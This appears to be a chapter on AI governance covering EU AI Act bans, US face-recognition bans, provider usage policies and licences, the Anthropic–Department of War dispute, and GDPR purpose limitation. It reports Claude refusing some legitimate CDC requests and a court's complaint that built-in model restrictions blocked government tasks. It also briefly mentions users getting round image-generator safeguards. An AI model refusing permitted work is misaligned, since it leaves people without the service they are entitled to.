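The ban on live face recognition is really a ban with a licensing system attached. Police may use the technology in public places only where national law authorises it, and only for three aims:

- looking for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
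- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

If police believe that a kidnapper is taking a child through a railway station, they may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Before using the system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority, which must set limits on time, place and the people concerned. In an urgent case, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they obtained. They must notify two regulators of each use, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the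 match alone.

That last rule addresses part of what went wrong in Florida, where police allegedly relied on a match instead of investigating. But the ban would not have covered that search even if it had taken place in the EU, because it applies only to identification in "real time". Running a still image from a recording through a database falls under the high-risk rules instead. The ban also covers only use, so companies may still sell the systems. And it applies only to law enforcement, so it does not stop a shop from scanning its customers' faces, though the shop must justify doing so under the GDPR.

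### Intimate images and child abuse material

In late December 2025, Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures, and users created and shared large numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved the law containing the new bans by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It also postponed the high-risk duties, so the vote does not measure support for the bans alone.

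A ban limited to apps designed for the purpose would have missed Grok, while a ban on every system with the capability would have covered many useful products. The European Union's legislators therefore wrote separate tests for providers and deployers into a new paragraph of Article 5.

A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if the system's design makes it possible to produce such material, people could foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

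| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs without checking their consent, and a website uses it to do so | Breach | Breach |
| A general generator readily makes fake nudes and has no effective safeguards, but an advertising agency uses it only for pictures of furniture | Breach | No breach |
| A magazine gets round a general generator's state-of-the-art safeguards to make a fake nude of an actor | No breach if the provider takes adequate steps once it learns of the misuse | Breach |

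Under the European Union's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account the ways users can be expected to get around them. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and pictures, watch for abuse and act on complaints. Which measures are reasonable depends on the system and how the provider releases it. This should help a provider that publishes a model openly and cannot control copies on other people's computers, but regulators must still decide how much such a provider has to do before publication.

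The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it leaves out cartoons and physically impossible bodies. The person must look realistic but the setting need not, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count. The ban does not cover medical images made with the patient's consent or virtual clothing try-on tools that expose no intimate parts. A provider whose system is meant to make sexual images of real people must include a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent.

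The Act's deployer test also excludes people who use AI privately, so the ban does not apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. In this case the ban can apply only to the provider, and any action against the teenager has to come under other laws.

### Bans in practice

US cities' bans on police face recognition have a longer record. San Francisco adopted one in 2019 and Austin in 2020. Douglas MacMillan reported in The Washington Post in 2024 that San Francisco police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, and Austin police at least 13. The San Francisco searches produced no matches, but some of the Austin searches apparently did.

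As well as covering face recognition software, San Francisco's ordinance already prohibited city departments from using information obtained through it, unless they received the information without asking. Police officers' requests for neighbouring agencies to run searches therefore broke the rules, as a police spokesman acknowledged, but the department faced no consequences from the city. The ordinance's weaknesses were that it could not bind those agencies and that officers could easily send them requests nobody at city hall would see.

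Later ordinances addressed some of this. Boston's June 2020 ordinance also prohibits agreements with third parties to obtain or use face recognition on the city's behalf. Officials there may use evidence from somebody else's search only if no one in the city government asked for the search. Portland, Oregon, extended its restrictions to private businesses in places open to the public. These ordinances don't reveal when officials request searches, so for a ban to work, a city also needs to record requests and have someone outside the police check the records.

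Five and 13 are small numbers for large police departments, which suggests that the bans greatly reduced the use of the technology without ending it. The evidence is weak, though, because the figures are minimums and nobody knows how many searches the departments would have run without a ban.

Less information is available about Article 5. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities are responsible for most other enforcement. The Commission's August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, described new AI Office powers over those models, but none concerning the Article 5 bans.

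As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any authority has penalised anyone under Article 5. Some websites report fines or official notices for prohibited practices, but these reports do not come from regulators. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by an independent information site. The intimate image and child abuse bans took effect only in December 2026, too recently to have an enforcement record.

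The Hungarian bank case is still the best-documented European case on a practice that Article 5 now bans. The data protection authority decided it in 2022, when no such ban existed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voices and stressed that employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. Data protection law could thus reach the same result, but this took a detailed assessment of one bank after the analysis had taken place. Under a ban, every employer knows in advance that the practice is prohibited.

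A regulator can also ban a single company from using AI in a particular way. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance. The company had used it in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable care to test the system or train its staff.

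The order against Rite Aid responded to malfunctions and carelessness, and it left other shops free to use the same technology. Such a ban can stop a company from using a system it has shown it cannot run safely, but it does not settle whether shops should scan their customers' faces at all. The order will also provide little evidence about compliance, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

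In August 2025, Illinois banned some uses of AI across the whole therapy profession. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect clients' emotions. They may use AI for administrative work, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

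The law regulates therapy, a service that the state already licenses, so it does not have to define a dangerous kind of software. It covers an app advertised as a therapist, however good its advice. But it exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A company can therefore try to avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a wellness companion, even if lonely or depressed people use it in much the same way as a therapy app.

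## Restrictions that AI providers place on customers

A provider can forbid uses of its AI system that the law allows, and it can act faster than a legislature because it needs only terms that customers will accept. But the people these terms protect are often not the customers. A call handler whose employer uses AI to analyse her voice has no contract with the provider, and she can rarely sue if her employer breaks the provider's terms. She depends on the provider to notice the breach and act against a paying customer.

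Providers have four main instruments, listed here from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Instrument | What it is | How the provider notices a breach | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider's own rules for all its customers | Automated monitoring, if it runs the model itself; complaints; press reports | Block requests, warn the customer or suspend the account |
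| Licence with forbidden uses | Conditions attached to a model that people can download | Mostly by chance, from complaints, publications or the press | Demand that the user stop, or sue |
| Negotiated contract term | A promise that one customer makes after bargaining | Audits or reports, if the contract provides for them | Demand compliance, claim damages or end the contract |
| Refusal or withdrawal of service | A decision not to supply a customer, or to stop | Refusal needs no breach; withdrawal relies on the evidence above | Switch off whatever it runs itself and withhold new versions |

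A provider can change its usage policy at any time. A licence still applies to copies that people have already downloaded, and a negotiated term changes only if both sides agree. A provider can refuse service without the customer's cooperation.

Enforcement depends more on whose computers run the model than on the form the restrictions take. A provider that runs the model itself can monitor compliance with even a weak policy and cut off a customer who breaks it, but it usually can't do either once it has given the customer a copy of the model.

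### Usage policies

The US company Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing, Anthropic has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this policy as one of three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Under the policy, customers agree not to use Claude for specified purposes. Anthropic also trains the model to follow certain values and runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

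Automated safeguards work best when the request reveals the harm, as when somebody asks how to make a chemical weapon. Many ethical harms can't be detected this way. If a manager asks a model to summarise recorded calls, the request looks the same whether the manager wants to improve the sales script or find out which employees are unhappy. The provider will probably learn of the second purpose only if an employee complains.

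Safeguards can also block legitimate uses. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

### Licences for open models

Some developers publish a model for anyone to download, so they have no customer account to suspend. Since 2018, they have been able to use Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people use and share a model on condition that they avoid listed uses. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

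These licences have spread quickly. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 repositories of software and models had adopted them, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The figure probably overstates the number of developers who deliberately chose restrictions, because anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions. McDuff and colleagues interviewed people about the licences and grouped their clauses by similarity. They concluded that developers should standardise the clauses, because many different versions could confuse users and weaken the licences' effect. They also concluded that some fields, such as medicine, need their own clauses.

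*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that developers increasingly adopt such licences and tend to choose similar combinations of clauses. Adoption figures do not measure compliance, and the paper calls for more research on whether the licences work and for new tools to track whether users obey them.

There are good reasons to expect weak enforcement. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for these licences, gives the example of a large corporation misusing the model of an independent developer, who may be a volunteer unable to afford a lawsuit. The proposal notes that a company offering its model as an online service can end a customer's access, which is cheaper and quicker than going to court. It also notes that developers cannot add such restrictions to code first released under some common open-source licences, such as version 3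 of the GPL.

A RAIL licence can still influence organisations that want to follow the rules. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model if its licence forbids medical advice, even though the developer would never find out that the hospital had used it. A RAIL licence has much less effect on somebody who wants to make fake nudes at home.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. This policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

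The Department at first accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop these two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

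#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the risk of malfunction, telling the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

Anthropic went further in its objection to mass surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, officials may be allowed to collect separate scraps of information about a person, and AI could let them combine these scraps for millions of people at once. That would be an ethical harm even if every resulting profile were accurate. Anthropic also worried that Claude might malfunction and collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

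#### The government's reasons

The government mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should make decisions about military operations, because they answer to the public for them and a company's executives do not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

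The Department also had a practical concern, because commanders need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that, according to media reports in the court record, the questions concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

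These are good reasons for the Department to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepted that the Department could do so and offered to help with the change. The lawsuits were about the measures the government took beyond changing suppliers.

#### The designations

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

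Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers whose products could expose its systems to threats such as spying or sabotage.

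Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the more recent law sends disputes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm", according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The courts' final rulings also differed.

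| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a law on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other covert subversion | Also open manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Advance notice | The government had to give it | A later chance to respond was enough |
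| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about the contract talks in an email that said "I think we are very close here". Lin also blocked nine agencies from carrying out Trump's order and struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with the company, but she left the Department free to choose a different supplier.

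In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the broader 2018 law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. He accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

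Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant it to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to either accept the Secretary's terms or face a designation.

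The free speech question depended largely on timing. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Department acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin had in effect already answered this by pointing out that the contract restrictions had also existed for two years without causing trouble. The dates cannot settle the matter, because Amodei refused the contract term and made his public criticism in the same statement. Lin therefore relied on other evidence, particularly Hegseth's attacks on the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" and the memorandum's complaints about its statements to the press. The majority thought that Hegseth's post was still about the contract.

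Together, the two rulings leave Claude excluded from the Department's systems and from contractors' work for the Department. Other agencies may use it, and military contractors may use it in their other work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings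 that favoured the government.

### Where contractual limits stop being enforceable

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could not sabotage military operations because, once the Department has installed Claude in a classified system, the company has no access to the model, cannot see how anyone uses it and has no technical means to disable or alter it. The Department's version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for the Department "a purely contractual limit".

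If an official used Claude to search through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would not see the requests. Even if the company found out, the model would keep running. Anthropic could claim a breach of contract, but the evidence would probably be classified. Its only other option would be to refuse to supply the next version. The ban on mass surveillance therefore depended on the Department's willingness to obey it, or on an insider reporting a breach.

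Asking questions is the easiest way to detect a breach, but the dispute shows that it can be risky. Michael's memorandum cited the executive's questions about a military operation as a reason to distrust Anthropic, even though the company had not tried to stop the operation. A contract could instead let an independent inspector with a security clearance examine the monitor's records and report breaches to both sides. The provider would not need to see the operations.

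A provider can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model will keep refusing them after the provider hands it over. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted these built-in restrictions against Anthropic. When the company argued that it had no "kill switch", the majority noted that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Department will need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

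If the ruling stands, a supplier to the US government may be unable to enforce a limit that exists only in a contract, while building the limit into the model may contribute to the supplier being deemed a security risk. The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Companies with less money than Anthropic may decide not to ask for restrictions.

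Even a successful refusal only stops the customer from using one company's product. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic.

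### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft had more control over its customer because it ran the service on its own computers. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate.

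On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The review covered Microsoft's own business records but not the customer's data, because the company had promised to keep that data private. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

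The case shows that a provider may be able to switch off a service yet not notice how a customer uses it. In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft could see from its billing records how much storage a customer bought, but not whose calls were stored there. It took reporters with sources inside the military to connect the storage to the calls, and most misuse will never attract that much attention.

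It was also too late to undo the surveillance when Microsoft stopped supplying services for it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If the unit could continue the surveillance elsewhere, the people in the recordings gained little from Microsoft's decision. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

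### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In its revised principles, it promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer rules out either use by name.

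Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. These are also arguments for serving customers whom Google would have turned away under its old pledge, though they are serious ones, and a company may have good reasons to revise a promise it made seven years earlier.

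Anyone could see that Google had dropped the pledge, because both versions were public. A breach while the pledge was in force would have been much harder to detect, since outsiders rarely see what a company builds for a military customer. Google could also withdraw the pledge without anyone's permission, because it had not made the promise to a specific party.

Writing the same limits into contracts would have made them only somewhat more durable. Google would have needed each customer's consent to remove them, but a customer that wanted to build weapons or watch people would have given it, and the people being watched would have had no say. A statutory ban protects those people better in this respect, because the provider and the customer cannot agree to drop it.

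## Stating a purpose and judging a new use

Most uses of AI are not prohibited by law or by AI providers. For these uses, an organisation's reason for collecting people's data largely determines what it may do with the data. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR lets an organisation collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, and forbids it to use the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes.

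A specified purpose is precise enough to tell which uses fall outside it. "Marketing" and "future research" are usually too vague. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough either, because customers who read those words cannot foresee what a company will do with their data. An explicit purpose is stated clearly enough that the organisation's staff, the regulator and the people concerned understand it in the same way. A legitimate purpose complies with the law in general, including employment and discrimination law. Charging customers different prices according to their ethnicity is not a legitimate purpose, even if a shop states it openly.

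Without the second half of the rule, an organisation could state a proper purpose and then drift away from it. Suppose a bus company makes its drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift. The device records the time of every test, and managers later start using these records to catch drivers who arrive late. This is function creep, the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond those first stated. The device has made no error, but the drivers agreed to an alcohol test and are now also being monitored for lateness.

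### When a new use is compatible

A new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) requires the organisation to weigh five factors, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* lists:

1. **The link between the purposes.** The EU's Court of Justice looks for "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link", according to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*. Checking punctuality has no such link with checking for alcohol.
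2. **The context of collection.** This covers the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned, and what they could reasonably expect. Drivers who must take a test to keep their jobs have little control over what happens to the results.
3. **The nature of the data.** There is less room for new uses of health data, criminal records and other sensitive information.
4. **The consequences for the people concerned.** These can be good or bad. Using a vehicle register to warn owners about faulty brakes is easier to justify than using it to sell them insurance.
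5. **Safeguards.** Examples are encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The factors do not add up to a score, and a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. The organisation that wants the new use also weighs the factors, and a regulator may never see its conclusion.

Purposes often change more than once. A shop might collect addresses for deliveries, reuse them to recommend products and then use the recommendation data to predict who will pay higher prices. Funta and Kohlenz argue that the shop must compare each new use with the original purpose, delivery. If it could compare each use only with the one before, a series of small changes could lead to a use unrelated to delivery.

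Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, explains in *Further processing of personal data* that an organisation can skip the test if the people concerned consent, or if EU or national law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. The GDPR also treats research and statistics as compatible purposes if there are proper safeguards. Funta and Kohlenz think companies can rarely use this route for sales software, because the software is meant to influence individual customers.

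Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis, one of the GDPR's permitted grounds for using personal data. The GDPR's preamble states that it does not, and the Court of Justice quoted that passage in a case about the Hungarian internet company Digi (CJEU, 2022). Funta and Kohlenz argue that a separate basis is needed because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires both a specified purpose and a legitimate basis. An organisation that identifies a legal basis for the new use satisfies both views.

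### Changing the purpose of an AI system

Under the EU AI Act, the provider states a purpose for the system rather than for the data. If a deployer changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. For example, once the high-risk duties take effect, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants will have to manage the system's risks, document it and assess whether it complies with the Act.

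According to the law firm Steptoe, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. It has no such obligation if it expressly prohibited changing the system into a high-risk one, so providers have good reason to include that prohibition in every manual. A deployer that ignores it will have all of a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, which may be the rule's main deterrent.

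The Act does not require the new use to resemble the old one. A deployer may put a low-risk tool to a high-risk use if it meets the duties. A change from one low-risk use to another triggers no duties under this rule. The GDPR's compatibility test applies to either change if it involves personal data.

### Writing a purpose that someone can enforce

Suppose a city uses a model to predict which of its tenants will soon need debt advice. It could describe the purpose as "supporting residents and improving housing services", but almost anything a housing office does would fit that description. The table compares this wording with a version an auditor could check.

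| Element | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Improving housing services | Whether a debt adviser offers a tenant a free appointment |
| People affected | Residents | Adults named on the tenancy of a city-owned home |
| Permitted output | Insights into need | One list a month of up to 200 names, without scores |
| Permitted users | Authorised staff | The city's eight debt advisers; one analyst, for maintenance only |
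| Excluded uses | Unlawful uses | Rent enforcement, eviction, fraud checks and decisions on benefits |
| End date | As long as necessary | Model withdrawn on 31 December 2028; each list deleted after 90 days |

The most important element of a purpose statement is the decision that the prediction will inform, because the same prediction can help or harm a tenant depending on how someone uses it. The statement should also exclude by name the unintended uses that colleagues are most likely to request. These are usually easy to guess, because the requests come from departments that would find the output convenient.

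PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, advises organisations to treat training a model and using it as separate purposes. So the city would need a second, shorter statement covering the records it uses to train the model. The guidance also recommends reviewing the purposes regularly and telling people about them.

### From debt advice to eviction checks

The city's housing office now asks for the monthly list so that it can select tenants for checks on unpaid rent and illegal subletting. These checks can end in eviction. The purpose statement excludes this use, so the office proposes to amend the statement. The city may rewrite its own statement, but it must still compare the new use with the purposes for which it collected the data.

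The model uses the tenants' rent accounts and the household budgets that some of them gave to debt advisers. A few of these budgets mention illness. The city told tenants it would use this information to offer them free, confidential advice.

The purposes are fairly closely linked for the rent accounts but only weakly linked for the list. The city collected the rent accounts to manage its tenancies, which includes pursuing unpaid rent, so the housing office has a reasonable argument there. But the list also draws on budgets that tenants handed over to get advice, and nobody can now separate the two sources. Debt advice is meant to help people keep their homes, which these checks may cause them to lose.

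The context counts heavily against the new use. The city is the tenants' landlord, many of them could not easily move, and it promised them confidentiality. No reasonable tenant would expect a conversation with a debt adviser to lead to a visit from an inspector. The nature of the data also counts against the new use, because financial troubles are private and the GDPR gives special protection to information about illness.

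A tenant could lose her home as a result of the new use. Some checks might do good, for instance by freeing an illegally sublet flat for a family on the waiting list, but the city has no evidence that the model, which predicts debt, can also find subletting. Even a perfect prediction of debt would show only that a tenant is about to struggle, which is not a breach of the tenancy. Once tenants heard about the checks, those in difficulty would also have a reason to avoid the advisers.

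Safeguards would not change much. Pseudonymisation is useless here because the office needs names and addresses. The city could write to the tenants first and have an official review each case. This would make the checks fairer but no closer to the original purpose.

The new use is therefore incompatible, and the city should refuse it. Only the link supports the office's case, and only for the rent accounts, which the office can keep using to pursue arrears as it did before the model existed. The office could not rely on consent, since few tenants would feel free to refuse their landlord. A national law could allow the checks if they were necessary and proportionate, but the office has not cited one.

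The AI Act would probably be another obstacle, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to withdraw essential assistance. If the city had bought the system as a debt advice tool, using it to withdraw assistance would make the city the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Meeting those duties would not make the new use of the data compatible with the original purpose.

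Other requests would pass, such as one from the advice service to count the names on last year's lists and decide how many advisers each district needs. The new purpose would follow closely from the old one, and no tenant would lose anything.

### Keeping a system within its purpose

Refusing a new use achieves little if the housing office can still open the list. Four controls can help, and each has a typical way of failing.

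Access rights tied to a purpose allow only the eight advisers to open the list. These controls fail when a permitted user passes the list on, or when an adviser moves to the housing office and keeps her old login. People who do two jobs are a particular problem, because the software cannot detect which job they are doing.

Logs record who opened what, when and for what stated reason. They can expose an adviser who looks up a tenant she has no appointment with, but only if somebody reads them. Staff may also type the same stock reason every time, and logs don't record what someone does after reading a list.

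Separate approval means that someone outside the department that wants a new use must agree to it and record why. The approver needs the original purpose statement, because a request can look minor compared with the latest exception. The control fails if the approver reports to the manager who made the request, or if staff never ask for approval because they do not see what they are doing as a new use.

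Deletion dates are the most reliable of the four, since nobody can misuse data that no longer exist, but they fail when someone forgets a copy. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing, according to Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*. The copy still existed in September 2019, when an ethical hacker got into it. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that the Court of Justice ruled that a company may create such a database if testing is compatible with the purposes it collected the data for, but may not keep it for longer than the tests require.

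### TraceTogether

These controls work inside an organisation and cannot stop an outside body with a legal power to demand the data. Singapore's government discovered this with TraceTogether, a contact tracing system it launched in March 2020. TraceTogether did not depend on AI, but any system that holds useful information about people could be subject to the same kind of demand.

TraceTogether used Bluetooth signals to record which users had been near each other. Phones stored the encrypted records for 25 days, and the health authorities received them only to trace an infected person's contacts. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing, and Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, repeated the promise publicly in June 2020. By early January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small device that did the same job.

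That month, a home affairs minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand information for investigations. Balakrishnan then disclosed that they had already done so once, in a murder case, and admitted that he had not been thinking of the Code when he made his promise. In February, Parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data could face up to two years in prison.

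The government argued that the police should not have to ignore evidence that might solve the gravest crimes. Many people would agree, but the government should have made that argument before users joined. The new law restricted the police more than the Code had done, and it made the limit legally binding, which the ministers' promise was not. It also confirmed an exception that users had not known about when they signed up.

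The Code was already in force when the government made the promise, so a lawyer could have found the conflict before the launch. Anyone who writes a purpose statement should check which authorities can override it, and either tell people about those powers or get the law changed first. The short storage period also helped, because the police could not demand records that phones had already deleted.

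### Uses that nobody foresaw

The main objection to purpose limitation is that machine learning finds patterns nobody was looking for. Funta and Kohlenz accept that its results "cannot be fully determined" in advance. Critics argue that if an organisation must name every purpose at the start, it will either miss valuable uses or write a purpose vague enough to allow them all.

Part of the answer is that a purpose limits what an organisation does with a pattern, and the organisation can usually judge a use once it has found the pattern. For example, the city's analyst might notice that the tenants on the debt list are concentrated in a few buildings, where faulty heating is driving up their bills. Using the list to get the heating repaired would easily pass the compatibility test, even though nobody specified that use. If the list also predicted who will default on a car loan, selling it to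 a lender would fail the test. PANELFIT recommends this kind of reassessment whenever a system produces unexpected results.

An organisation can also ask people for consent after the discovery. Funta and Kohlenz think consent suits machine learning badly, because people cannot foresee what they are agreeing to. This is much less of a problem once the organisation can describe the new use. But the organisation has to be able to reach the people concerned, and they have to be free to refuse. PANELFIT points out that developers who merge large datasets often have no continuing contact with the people in them.

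The objection still has some force for those developers, and purpose limitation will sometimes delay or prevent a use that would have helped people. But the harder a use is to foresee, the less people could have considered it when they handed over their data. That is a reason to examine new uses as they appear, which the compatibility test already allows.

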